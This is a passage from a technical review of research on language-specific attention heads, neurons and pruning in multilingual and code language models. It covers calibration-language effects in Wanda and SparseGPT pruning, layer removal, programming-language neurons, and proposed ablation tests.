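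The past-tense heads may also have a use in Chinese that the test sentences don't show. Chinese verbs don't change for tense, but speakers often add the particle *le* to show that an action is complete. The two heads promote Chinese verbs with this particle as well as English past forms. Since the expected Chinese answers leave the particle out, promoting it can only do harm in this test. This would fit with the correct Chinese verb rising by about five places when the two heads were off. The same heads might be useful in Chinese stories about past events.

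The search also could not have found a head needed only for Chinese. Path patching requires two contrasting forms, such as "walk" and "walked", so Zhang and colleagues could run it only in English for this task. Comparing Chinese verbs with and without *le* would make it possible to search for Chinese-only heads.

### Why a head might serve only one language

The simplest explanation for language-specific heads is that a model uses the same heads for what its languages have in common and separate heads for what only some of them need. The name task, the verb-copying heads and the alignment heads fit this account. The past-tense heads fit it too, although the model mostly doesn't need them.

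With only two languages, however, a head for tense marking looks the same as a head for English. German and Spanish mark the past tense on the verb, while Vietnamese, like Chinese, does not. If the head in layer 19 were also active in German and Spanish but not in Vietnamese, it would be specific to a type of grammar and not to a language. A similar test of the heads that LAHIS finds could check whether languages with similar grammar share more of them.

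Retrieval is harder to explain in this way. A model has to copy names and facts from earlier in a text in every language, yet 12 to 26 percent of the retrieval heads passed the threshold in only one. Chance and differences between the needles may account for many of these heads, but the 43 English-only heads in Phi-3.5 are too many to explain so easily. They seem to reflect how the model learned English, or how badly it does the task in other languages, more than any requirement peculiar to English. Grammar also doesn't fully explain why the XLM-R head helps in Swahili but does harm in Turkish, which has similarly complex words.

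Training history may partly explain why some retrieval heads work in only one language. *Token Alignment Heads* describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained from scratch. The share of alignment heads rose to about 8 percent in the first 8,000 steps, while translation quality improved sharply. The share then fell to about 5 percent and ended at 2.6 percent after 952,000 steps, so many heads that could align words early in training later stopped doing so. If retrieval heads develop in a similar way, some single-language heads could once have been shared across languages, while others may have served one language from the start. Scoring the heads in each language at several points during training would distinguish the two.

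## Pruning Llama-3 and Aya-23 with text in seven languages

Anyone pruning a multilingual model for use in Arabic has to choose the calibration text that determines what is removed. Earlier pruning research mostly used English. Kurz, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared seven calibration languages on Llama-3 and Aya-23 in *Investigating Language-Specific Calibration for Pruning Multilingual Large Language Models*, which they later revised and renamed *On the Limitations of Language Targeted Pruning*. They removed individual weights, the numbers in the model's matrices, rather than whole heads. Llama-3-8B has about 8 billion weights but only 1,024 heads. The experiment directly tests whether the calibration language matters for pruning, but provides only indirect evidence about heads.

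### How Wanda and SparseGPT choose weights

Kurz and colleagues used two pruning methods, Wanda and SparseGPT, neither of which trains the model further. Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the size of its input on the calibration text. Choenni and Titov (2025), in *M-Wanda*, give the score as

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

Here $W_{ij}$ is the weight that connects input $j$ to output $i$. The norm $\lVert X_j \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared values of input $j$ over all tokens in the calibration text. Wanda gives even a large weight a low score if its input is always close to zero, because removing the weight hardly changes the output.

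Suppose an output has only two weights and Wanda must remove one. The numbers are invented. The input sizes are typical values per token, which give the same ranking as the full sums.

| | Size of weight | Input size, English | Score, English | Input size, Arabic | Score, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Weight 2 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.9 | 4 | 1.2 |

With English text, Wanda removes weight 2. With Arabic text, it removes weight 1.

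A weight's score is also the typical error that removing it causes in the output. Calibrating in Arabic therefore raises the error on English only from 0.9 to 1.0, while calibrating in English raises the error on Arabic from 0.5 to 1.2. On mixed text, the square of each weight's score is a weighted average of the squares of its English and Arabic scores. Wanda switches from removing weight 2 to removing weight 1 once Arabic makes up more than about 14 percent of the tokens.

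SparseGPT also changes the weights that remain. It looks for a pruned matrix $\hat{W}$ whose outputs on the calibration text $X$ are as close as possible to those of the original matrix:

$$\min_{\hat{W}} \lVert WX - \hat{W}X \rVert^2$$

When SparseGPT removes a weight, it adjusts others to compensate. If the two inputs in the example always had the same value in English, it could remove the weight of 0.3 and raise the other from 0.5 to 0.8 without any error. But if the second input is twice the first in Arabic, the output should be 1.1 times the first input, and the adjusted matrix gives only 0.8 times. The calibration text therefore affects both which weights are removed and the values of those that remain.

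### Arabic suffers more from English than English from Arabic

For each of the seven languages, Kurz and colleagues used 128 sequences of text to choose which half of the weights to remove, then tested the pruned model in all seven. The table shows perplexity for Llama-3-8B pruned with SparseGPT.

| Calibration text | Perplexity on Arabic | Perplexity on English |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 17.2 | 14.0 |
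| English | 34.4 | 13.0 |

Calibrating on English text instead of Arabic doubles the pruned model's perplexity on Arabic, which adds 0.69 to the loss per token. Calibrating on Arabic instead of English adds only 0.07 to the loss on English. These increases are on top of whatever damage pruning does with the right calibration text.

The invented weights have the same asymmetry, which can arise whenever a choice is close for English but not for Arabic. Another, simpler reason may be that Arabic web pages often contain English names, product labels and addresses, while English pages contain hardly any Arabic. An Arabic sample could then act as a sample with a little English mixed in, and in the example a modest share of the second language was enough to change the choice. Removing all Latin-script text from the Arabic sample and pruning again would test this.

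Pruning without any calibration text doesn't avoid the problem. When Choenni and Titov removed the smallest weights regardless of their inputs, performance in the Llama models stayed reasonable in English but collapsed in other languages. The sizes of the weights evidently already favour English, probably because most of the training text was English.

### Lower perplexity without better answers

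On downstream tasks, which test whether the model can use what it knows, the target language was the best calibration language in only 26 of 50 comparisons. Calibrating on Arabic text, for example, may therefore not preserve what the model needs to answer Arabic questions correctly.

That is still far more often than the roughly 7 in 50 comparisons expected by chance if all seven languages were equally good. The comparisons share models and tests, so they are not independent, but the result still suggests that the calibration language matters for tasks. Calibrating with the target language doesn't reliably give the best score, though, since another language did at least as well about half the time. The count also doesn't show how large the differences were, and some of the 24 exceptions could be differences of a few questions.

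Perplexity can improve while task scores fall, because perplexity is computed from the average loss over all tokens. Most tokens are easy for a model that knows the language's spelling, grammar and common phrases, and only a few depend on knowing a fact. Suppose that 95 of 100 tokens are easy. If a change of calibration text lowers the loss by 0.75 on those and raises it by 0.3 on the other five, the average loss falls by 0.70. This roughly halves perplexity, although the model has become worse at recalling facts.

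Kurz and colleagues similarly argue that pruning preserves the strongest features, including those that mark the language, but damages finer features that the model uses for knowledge and reasoning in all languages. Calibrating in the target language can't prevent this damage, because both pruning methods are designed to keep large values accurate.

They examined the pruned models' attention-layer outputs, patterns of removed weights and individual neurons. One measure, the signal-to-noise ratio, divides the squared size of the original output by the squared size of the change that pruning caused. The ratio was high when the calibration text was in the target language, so by this measure the pruned model stayed close to the original.

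But pruning can remove something essential and still give a high ratio. For example, an output could have a component of size 10 that indicates Arabic and a component of size 1 that separates the right answer from a wrong one. Removing the small component gives a ratio of 101 to 1. Shrinking the Arabic component from 10 to 8 gives only about 25 to 1, although the output still separates the right answer from the wrong one. Given these two options, a method that minimises the total error would remove the small component.

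This account fits both the perplexity and the task results, but it is less certain that the lost features cause the wrong answers. Pruning half the weights changes a great deal at once, and comparing representations before and after doesn't show which change caused the errors. A stronger test would be to restore the shared features' original values in the pruned model, without changing anything else, and check whether the right answers return.

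### Calibrating with several languages

A sample that mixes languages is the obvious compromise for a model used for many languages. Choenni and Titov report that earlier studies, including the one by Kurz and colleagues, got better results from such mixtures. Their own experiments start from a mixture of 128 sequences, with 16 in English and eight in each of 14 other languages.

Even with this mixture, removing half the weights with Wanda substantially harmed the models. Perplexity rose clearly between 45 and 50 percent removal, most in underrepresented languages. English perplexity did not show this rise when the calibration text was English. On the downstream tasks, Llama-3-8B with half its weights removed did not outperform the intact 3-billion-parameter model, so the smaller model is the better choice for multilingual applications.

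Choenni and Titov suspected that averaging over the languages was part of the problem. With equal amounts of text per language, an input with a value of 0.26 in all 15 languages has the same norm as one with a value of 1 in a single language and 0 in the rest, so Wanda treats them alike. Their method, M-Wanda, adds a bonus for inputs whose average value varies a lot between languages compared with how much their values vary within each language. It also removes fewer weights in layers where the languages produce similar activations.

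M-Wanda's third change seems to work against the first. It multiplies each score by the share of tokens on which the input exceeds a threshold, to filter out rarely active inputs. The second input in the example is active in only one of 15 languages, so this factor would cut its score to a fifteenth, which only a very large bonus could offset. In principle, the factor penalises the most specialised inputs, though it matters less if the threshold is tiny and inputs are seldom exactly zero.

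The table shows average perplexity over the 15 languages with half the weights removed, on translated sentences with the same content in every language.

| Model | Smallest weights removed | Wanda | M-Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1 billion parameters | 17,605 | 63.29 | 59.56 |
| Llama-3, 3 billion | 1,579 | 26.42 | 24.56 |
| Llama-3, 8 billion | 403 | 19.59 | 18.57 |
| Aya-23-8B | 36.12 | 24.34 | 23.87 |

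M-Wanda's improvement over Wanda is consistent but small. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, perplexity fell in all 15 languages and scores rose on all six downstream tasks, raising the average from 56.60 to 57.77 percent. Perplexity and task scores improved together here, but this comparison changed the scoring rule and kept the calibration languages the same.

Aya-23-8B depends much less on the calibration text than the Llama model of the same size. Pruning without the text makes Aya's perplexity about 1.5 times as high as pruning with Wanda does, compared with 20 times as high for Llama. Aya supports all 15 languages in this test, so perhaps fewer of the weights that matter for Korean or Turkish are small.

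Choenni and Titov also tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 15 languages that were not in the calibration text, including Swahili, Zulu and Tamil. Average perplexity was 20.09 with Wanda and 18.98 with M-Wanda, a slightly larger relative improvement than for the calibration languages. If the gain came mainly from keeping weights specific to the calibration languages, those languages should have improved more. It seems more likely that M-Wanda keeps weights that serve many languages, or that most of the gain comes from pruning some layers less than others.

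Calibrating on a mixture of languages has given similar results when pruning experts in mixture-of-experts models. *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts* (2026) describes pruned versions of GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, for translation from English into four languages. Choosing experts with data from all four languages worked about as well as using data from only the target language. Experts chosen for one target language often worked well for the others too. By contrast, *English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) reports that performance in Lithuanian declines when the calibration text is English. The two results are compatible because every calibration set in the translation study came from translation into another language, and none was purely English.

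Calibration samples in different languages, like the Wikipedia samples used to score heads, may also differ in subject and style. *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026) studies quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits instead of removing them. It uses both translations of one English calibration set and text originally written in each language. The translations keep the content the same across languages, and the original texts guard against effects of machine translation. Applied to pruning, this design would show how much of the Arabic result in Llama-3-8B comes from the language and how much from the topics of Arabic web pages.

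### Removing whole layers

Pandhare and Dhoka (2026), in *Calibration Language Shapes Block-Influence Pruning in Multilingual Language Models*, removed whole layers, heads and feed-forward blocks together, from three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Their score measures how much a layer changes the direction of the token vectors that pass through it:

$$\mathrm{BI}_l = 1 - \text{average cosine similarity between the vectors before and after layer } l$$

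A layer that leaves the direction unchanged scores 0 and is removed first. Pandhare and Dhoka computed the scores on Wikipedia text in English, Hindi, Marathi and Tamil, always with 150 passages, and measured perplexity on 200 other articles per language. They did not retrain the pruned models.

The late layers' scores were 21 to 56 percent higher in the Indian languages than in English, so English text makes these layers look more dispensable than they are. One possible reason is that late layers contribute more when the output is in a non-Latin script, as the heads that set the script in Llama-3.1-8B do. But Hindi, Marathi and Tamil all have non-Latin scripts, so the experiment can't separate the effect of script from that of other differences between these languages and English.

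Over all layers, the English ranking correlated with the Indian-language rankings at 0.90 to 0.98, but the lists of layers to remove often differed because they depend only on the bottom of the ranking. When six layers were to be removed from Qwen2.5-1.5B, the English list included a layer near the end of the model where each Indian-language list had one in the middle. Averaging the scores over English, Hindi and Marathi kept the late layer in the model. Perplexity with the English list was 1.45 times as high as with the averaged list in Hindi, 1.50 times in Marathi and 1.37 times in Tamil, which was not in the average. In Gemma-2-2B, the average did better than English in all three languages at every amount of pruning.

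In Llama-3.2-1B, the same remedy failed badly for Tamil. When two of the 16 layers were removed, selection by the average over three languages removed layer 14 instead of layer 13, which the English selection had removed. Compared with the English selection, this lowered perplexity in Hindi and Marathi but made it 17.5 times as high in Tamil. Selection with Tamil text alone would have kept both of those layers and removed layer 11. Both pruned models were badly damaged, however. Based on the increases that Pandhare and Dhoka report, perplexity on Tamil was about 4 times its original value with the English selection and 67 times with the average. Using a mixture of languages can therefore increase perplexity in a language that the mixture leaves out, at least in a model with so few layers.

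Pandhare and Dhoka also tested a rule that removes a layer only if it ranks low in every calibration language, which is close to taking the maximum over languages. In Gemma, with four or six layers removed, this rule led to the same poor choices as using English alone, while the plain average avoided them. Because the rule uses ranks, it doesn't account for how much higher a layer's score may be in Hindi than in English. Taking the maximum of the scores themselves might have worked better, but they did not try it.

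Wibowo, Song and colleagues, in *Multilingual Iterative Model Pruning*, also used calibration text in languages other than the target to choose which layers to remove, but they trained the model between rounds of pruning. This is closer to how a company would produce a small model. However, the training may partly repair a bad choice of layers before the model is tested, which makes it harder to separate the effect of language on layer selection from its effect on repair.

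### From weights to heads

Pruning with English calibration text could raise Arabic perplexity even if the model has no Arabic-specific heads. Every head could process both languages and still contain some weights that matter more for Arabic, and this pruning would remove those weights throughout the model.

Most of the damage may be outside the attention heads. In Llama-3-8B, the feed-forward blocks hold about four-fifths of the weights in the layers, and the pruning methods remove half of those weights too. Pruning only the attention matrices, once with English text and once with Arabic, would show how much of the doubling in perplexity comes from them.

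The two methods also differ in whether they could remove a head by accident. Wanda removes half the weights that feed each output, so every head keeps half the weights that compute its queries. But in the output projection, each output draws on all 32 heads of a layer. If one head produces very small values on English text, Wanda could remove nearly all the weights that pass its result on, which would come close to pruning the head. SparseGPT in its usual setting removes half the weights in each strip of 128 columns. In Llama-3-8B's output projection, a strip is exactly one head, so every head keeps half its output weights. With that setting, Arabic perplexity doubled even though no whole head was removed.

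One could look for language-specific heads with little compute by counting the output weights each head keeps after Wanda pruning. A head that keeps most of them when the calibration text is Arabic but few when it is English would be a good candidate. It would still need an ablation, because Wanda measures the size of a head's output, not whether the output helps. For example, the XLM-R head that helps in Swahili and harms 14 other languages could look equally important in all 15.

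Ma and colleagues' rankings of the heads in XLM-R correlated between languages about as strongly as Pandhare and Dhoka's rankings of layers, but the heads to prune could still differ between languages. In a model with 1,024 heads, one misplaced head would barely change the correlation.

Held and Yang pruned whole heads, as did Kim and colleagues, and in both studies using each language's own ranking mostly made little difference. But they measured accuracy and BLEU, not perplexity. Their results are closer to the mixed task results of Kurz and colleagues than to the large effect on Arabic perplexity.

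Liu and colleagues measured perplexity in each language, but they switched off the highest-scoring heads, whereas pruning removes the lowest-scoring ones first. Naufil switched off heads only one at a time. Repeating the experiment by Kurz and colleagues with attention heads would mean ranking the heads of Llama-3-8B separately on text in each of the seven languages, removing, say, the lowest-ranked quarter, and measuring perplexity and task scores in all seven. If removing heads based on the English ranking again doubled perplexity on Arabic, putting them back one by one would show whether a few of them caused most of the increase.

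## Programming languages

Programming languages are in some ways easier to compare than human languages. The same program can be written in Python, Java and Go with the same comments and variable names, and running the code a model writes shows whether it works. There is good evidence that some individual weights and neurons matter more for one programming language than for others. There is much less evidence about attention heads, and most of it comes from studies that treat code as a single domain.

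### Pruning with Python, Java, C++ or JavaScript

Puccioni, Farshin and colleagues (2025), in *Deriving Coding-Specific Sub-Models from LLMs using Resource-Efficient Pruning*, used the pruning method Wanda to remove half the weights of two code models, CodeLlama-7B and CodeLlama-13B, and two more general models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. They pruned each model separately with each of 13 calibration datasets. These were C4, a large collection of English web text, and three datasets each for Python code, mathematics, commonsense reasoning and translation.

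C4 was not the best calibration text for any model on any task, but this alone is weak evidence. If all 13 datasets were equally good, C4 would still miss first place in all 16 comparisons about 28 percent of the time. The stronger evidence is that the best dataset came from the task's own domain in all 16. Part of the advantage may come from a familiar format, since some calibration samples came from the same datasets as the test questions, though from different parts of them. For commonsense reasoning, the choice of dataset made little difference.

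Puccioni and colleagues then calibrated CodeLlama-13B on one programming language at a time. They tested it on four versions of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The table shows the percentage of problems for which at least one of ten attempts passed all the tests.

| Calibration text | Python | Java | C++ | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full model) | 71.0 | 68.3 | 64.1 | 67.7 |
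| Python | 61.0 | 55.2 | 54.2 | 59.3 |
| Java | 56.1 | 60.1 | 54.2 | 55.6 |
| C++ | 56.0 | 54.2 | 57.1 | 56.3 |
| JavaScript | 56.7 | 55.7 | 50.9 | 60.2 |

Each language did best when the calibration text was in that language. On average, pruning lowered performance by 8.2 points with calibration text in the same language and by 12.4 points with text in another. Matching the language therefore avoided about a third of the loss.

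For JavaScript, the advantage over Python text was only 0.9 points, or one or two problems. The samples may also differ in style, though this is less of a concern for Java and JavaScript, whose samples came from the same source. In each of these two languages, scores were about 4.5 points higher with text in that language than with text in the other. The comparison does not include C4, so it is unclear whether Java text preserves Python ability better than English web text does.

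For human languages, Kurz and colleagues found that calibrating on the target language worked best in only about half of their task comparisons. This kind of calibration may help more reliably with code, because one wrong keyword can make a program fail its tests, whereas a model can choose the right answer to an Arabic question even if its Arabic has become slightly worse.

### Comparing the pruning masks

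A pruning mask records which weights remain. Puccioni and colleagues compared masks by their Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the Jaccard similarity used earlier for lists of alignment heads:

$$d(A,B) = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose a matrix has eight weights. Pruning with mathematical text keeps weights 1, 2, 3 and 4, and pruning with translation text keeps 1, 2, 3 and 5. Of the five weights kept by at least one mask, three are kept by both, so the distance between the masks is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. Identical masks have a distance of 0. Two random masks that each keep half the weights of a large matrix have a distance of about 0.67, which is a more useful upper benchmark than 1.

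In Gemma, the masks from a mathematics dataset and a translation dataset were further apart than the masks from two mathematics datasets. The comparison uses only one pair of each kind, in the model that showed the clearest differences. Translation data also contains a second human language, so the gap may not come from the task alone.

Puccioni and colleagues did not compare the masks for Python, Java, C++ and JavaScript, so their results do not show whether masks differ more between domains than between programming languages. The test scores suggest that the four masks differ in ways that matter, but do not show by how much.

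The masks also provide little information about heads. Puccioni and colleagues illustrate the differences with a query matrix from Gemma's attention. Wanda keeps half of each head's query weights whatever the calibration text, and all heads in a layer receive the same inputs. A different text changes which inputs' weights Wanda tends to keep, but this part of the mask cannot be used to rank the heads.

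### Neurons for one programming language

A neuron in a feed-forward block computes one number for each token. Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, looked for neurons that are mostly active on one language. They used English Wikipedia and code in 11 languages, with up to 50,000 articles or files for each, and counted a neuron as active when its value was above zero. Let $p_c$ be the share of tokens in language $c$ on which a neuron is active, divided by the sum of these shares over all 12 languages. The entropy

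$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

is low when the activity is concentrated in a few languages. A neuron that is equally active in all 12 has an entropy of 2.48. One that is active on 60 percent of Rust tokens and 2 percent of tokens in every other language has an entropy of 1.22.

Kargaran and colleagues switched off 400 low-entropy neurons for each language and measured perplexity. In Llama 3.1 8B, this mostly raised perplexity on the language for which they had selected the neurons. The effect was less specific for Java and C#, whose internal representations are closely aligned with those of several other languages. In CodeLlama 7B, only the English neurons had a clearly larger effect on their own language than on others. Kargaran and colleagues suggest that CodeLlama's extra training on code led its programming languages to share neurons, but two models are too few to test this.

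The models also showed signs of sharing across languages when they translated code. Converting the vectors in the middle layers directly into words often gave English words or keywords from other programming languages. For example, when CodeLlama translated a Java loop into Rust, its middle layers gave "range" and "until", which aren't keywords in either language. Neurons exclusive to one programming language were mostly in the last three layers, where the model finalizes its prediction of the next token.

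Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, had less success with the entropy method when they tested whether Llama-3.1-8B could still write working programs with selected neurons switched off. Switching off the "Python" neurons lowered the JavaScript score more than the Python score: JavaScript fell from 40.9 to 26.0 percent, and Python from 46.3 to 42.8 percent. They suspected that shared keywords such as "for" and "while" make a measure based only on activity unreliable.

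Their replacement multiplies the size of a neuron's activation by the size of the loss gradient. A neuron counts as specific to a language only if its score for that language is at least 1.5 times its score for any other. This definition is stricter than the one used to find heads with LAHIS, which does not require a low score for other languages. The table shows the percentage of problems Llama-3.1-8B solved in three attempts on HumanEval-X, which has the same problems in five languages.

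| Neurons switched off | C++ | Java | Python | Go | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6 | 49.4 | 46.3 | 34.8 | 40.9 |
| 2,290 for C++ | 6.7 | 31.7 | 48.2 | 25.0 | 31.1 |
| 1,008 for Java | 43.3 | 27.4 | 45.1 | 35.3 | 45.7 |
| 4,656 for Python | 29.3 | 36.6 | 7.9 | 26.8 | 9.1 |
| 315 for Go | 38.4 | 49.4 | 44.5 | 4.3 | 43.9 |

The Go result is the clearest. With 315 neurons switched off, the model solved 7 Go problems instead of 57, but only 3 fewer Python problems. Switching off 315 random neurons reduced the number of Go problems solved by 3. The drop from 57 to 7 may overstate the damage to the model's ability to write Go, because Go's compiler rejects a program for something as minor as an unused variable. Measuring the model's loss on existing Go code would show the damage more precisely.

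The Python neurons are much less specific, since removing them lowered the JavaScript score nearly as much as the Python score. But in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, removing its Python neurons barely changed the JavaScript score. Whether two programming languages share neurons evidently depends on the model as well as on the languages.

Some of these neurons may be inside attention heads. Yin and colleagues switched off neurons in both attention and feed-forward blocks, and their percentages imply a total of about 1.4 million neurons, far more than the model has in its feed-forward blocks. Grouping the 315 Go neurons by head would show whether a few heads contain many of them.

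### Heads for code in general

Early research on heads in code models looked at their attention weights. CodeBERT is an encoder trained on code in several programming languages. *What Do They Capture?* (2022) reports that in Python, Java and PHP, its heads often link tokens that are close together in the syntax tree, a diagram of how a program's parts fit inside one another.

*Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models* (2022) extends the analysis to program logic, such as the link between the line that sets a variable and a line that uses it. In CodeBERT, 133 of the 144 heads favoured such links in Java and 115 did so in C and C++, with 114 heads in both groups. This overlap is only slightly larger than the 106 or so heads that two random groups of these sizes would share. The evidence of sharing is stronger for links between a condition and the lines that depend on it, where the groups had 65 and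 93 heads and 63 were in both, compared with about 42 expected by chance. As with translation models, attention weights alone do not show that the model needs these heads.

*Information Flow Routes* (2024) measures how much each head of Llama 2-7B adds to the token vectors. Some heads that contributed little on general English text contributed a lot on code, and these were not the heads that contributed most on arithmetic or non-English text. One of the code heads promotes words such as "return" and "returns", and another promotes "Java", "Android" and "iPhone", so at least part of their contribution is programming vocabulary. The paper treats code as one category and does not ablate the heads.

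In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) switched off random groups of attention heads, recorded the accuracy each time, and used a regression to estimate which heads caused the losses. This requires up to 50 times fewer evaluations than testing heads one by one, but it assumes that the effects of removing heads roughly add up, which can fail when one head compensates for the loss of another. In Llama and Qwen models, switching off five heads chosen for a task lowered performance on it by up to 60 percent and left performance on unrelated tasks largely unchanged.

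Bair and colleagues found their code heads with MBPP and also tested them on the original HumanEval. Both are collections of Python problems, so a head that matters only for Python would look the same in this experiment as a head for programming in general.

English text in the code data can also affect the results. *ALPS* (2025) reports that the most sensitive heads for code overlap noticeably with those for general tasks, while those for mathematics are more distinct. The paper suggests that the code datasets contain many English instructions. If so, some of the apparent code heads may process the instructions rather than the code.

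*Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion* (2025) finds that a few heads contribute most to predicting the correct closing parentheses, a task common to many programming languages. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) improved StarCoder2 models' Java completions by 13.6 percent by removing selected heads, although performance collapsed when they removed too many. Some heads may therefore interfere with Java, much as Held and Yang found harmful heads in XLM-R, but without results for other languages, we cannot tell whether the harm is specific to Java.

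### Shared heads and the choice of language

The best evidence for shared heads comes from Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*. They had Qwen2.5-Coder-32B write a function in C++, such as a palindrome check, and copied the output of selected heads into a run where it was writing a different function in Python. They used trainable gates to find the heads that made the model start the palindrome check in Python, and identified 122 of its 2,560 heads.

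In a further test, they took these heads' combined output just before the model wrote a given step in Python and added it while the model completed an empty C++ function. The model carried out at least part of the same step in C++ in up to 96 percent of cases. These heads therefore carry syntax-independent information about what to do next. Yet blocking the 122 heads from attending to the task and code left performance largely intact, while doing the same to a broader set of 250 lowered it sharply.

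The selection favored heads whose output worked in another language, so it could not have found Python-only heads. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) mentions similar evidence of sharing from North and colleagues, who found heads that convey variable types in three programming languages.

Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, come closest to ranking heads by programming language. They asked which components make ten code models write Rust, C# or PHP instead of Python. Their prompts contain a short function followed by a label such as "language: rust", and the model must then begin a new function. The score is the total probability of tokens typical of the target language minus that of tokens typical of Python:

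$$\Delta = \sum_{v \in V_{\text{target}}} p(v) - \sum_{v \in V_{\text{Python}}} p(v)$$

If Rust tokens such as "fn" have a total probability of 0.85 and Python tokens 0.05, $\Delta$ is 0.80. Kumar and colleagues replaced the output of each head and feed-forward block with its average and ranked the components by how far $\Delta$ fell. They then copied the top components' outputs from one prompt into another, for example from a Rust prompt into a Python prompt, to find a small group that shifts the model towards Rust.

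Attention heads appeared in the rankings, but the final groups consisted mostly of feed-forward blocks. Whether these groups beat random groups of the same size depended on the set-up. With the top 12 components, only 1 of the 15 combinations of base model and language produced a group that did, compared with 6 with the top 40. On natural code, where the next token was rarely a keyword that identified the language, the average difference in $\Delta$ between target-language and Python prompts fell from about 1.6 to 0.01, and no group beat chance.

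These rankings measure how a component affects the choice of language at one point. A head could be useless for this choice and still help the model keep track of Rust's types for the rest of the program. None of these studies ranks a model's heads for each of several programming languages by how much they help predict ordinary code.

### A test for heads specific to one programming language

HumanEval-X would be a natural starting point, since it has 164 problems in each of five languages. Kargaran and colleagues assembled another suitable dataset, with 581 matched snippets in each of seven languages. The versions usually have the same variable names and English comments.

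Comparing heads on ordinary code files can be misleading because the proportion of comments may differ between languages. For example, a hypothetical head G might help only with English comments, so that removing it adds 0.10 to the loss on every comment token. If comments make up 20 percent of the tokens in a Python sample and 5 percent in a C++ sample, removing head G would raise the average loss per token by 0.020 for Python and 0.005 for C++. The head would look four times as important for Python, although it does the same thing in both languages.

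Matched programs avoid most of this problem, and splitting the score by type of token would reveal the rest. For head $h$, language $c$ and token type $k$, the score could be

$$A_{h,c,k} = \frac{1}{P} \sum_{p=1}^{P} \; \sum_{t \in T_k(p,c)} \big[\ell_t(g_h = 0) - \ell_t\big]$$

where $P$ is the number of programs, $T_k(p,c)$ is the set of tokens of type $k$ in program $p$ in language $c$, and $\ell_t$ is the loss on token $t$. As with translated sentences, the score uses the total loss on each program, not the loss per token. The types could be comments, keywords that several of the languages share, keywords found in only one, names, and everything else.

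Comments also help a model predict the code that follows, so they need a second control. Running the test again without comments would show whether a head merely passes on information from the English text. For names, the test could reuse a control from Yin and colleagues, who replaced programmers' chosen names with random strings and kept only the programs that still passed their tests.

A shared head can also look language-specific because languages use different keywords for the same construct. Python starts a function definition with "def" and Go with "func", so a head that helps start definitions in both languages would affect different tokens. Comparing its effects on tokens with the same role would show that it is shared. Including both Java and C# would help separate Java-specific heads from heads for braces and type declarations, which should matter in both languages.

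For Llama-3.1-8B and the five languages of HumanEval-X, ablating each head in turn means processing about 840,000 short programs, which is far less work than processing the 52 million sentences Kim and colleagues' procedure required. The ablations would give 5,120 scores even before splitting them by token type, so candidate heads should be chosen using one half of the problems and retested on the other half to weed out chance results.

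The final step would be to switch off all of a language's candidate heads at once and measure the loss in every language, as Liu and colleagues did for human languages, with random heads from the same layers as a control. The model could also be tested on writing new programs with the heads off. If it wrote working Python when asked for Go, the heads would matter for choosing Go, whereas broken Go would suggest that they help it write the language.

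HumanEval's problems were originally written in Python and have been public for years, so models may have memorised more of the Python solutions than of those in other languages. Heads that help recall memorised text could then be mistaken for Python-specific heads, and only testing on newly written programs would rule that out.
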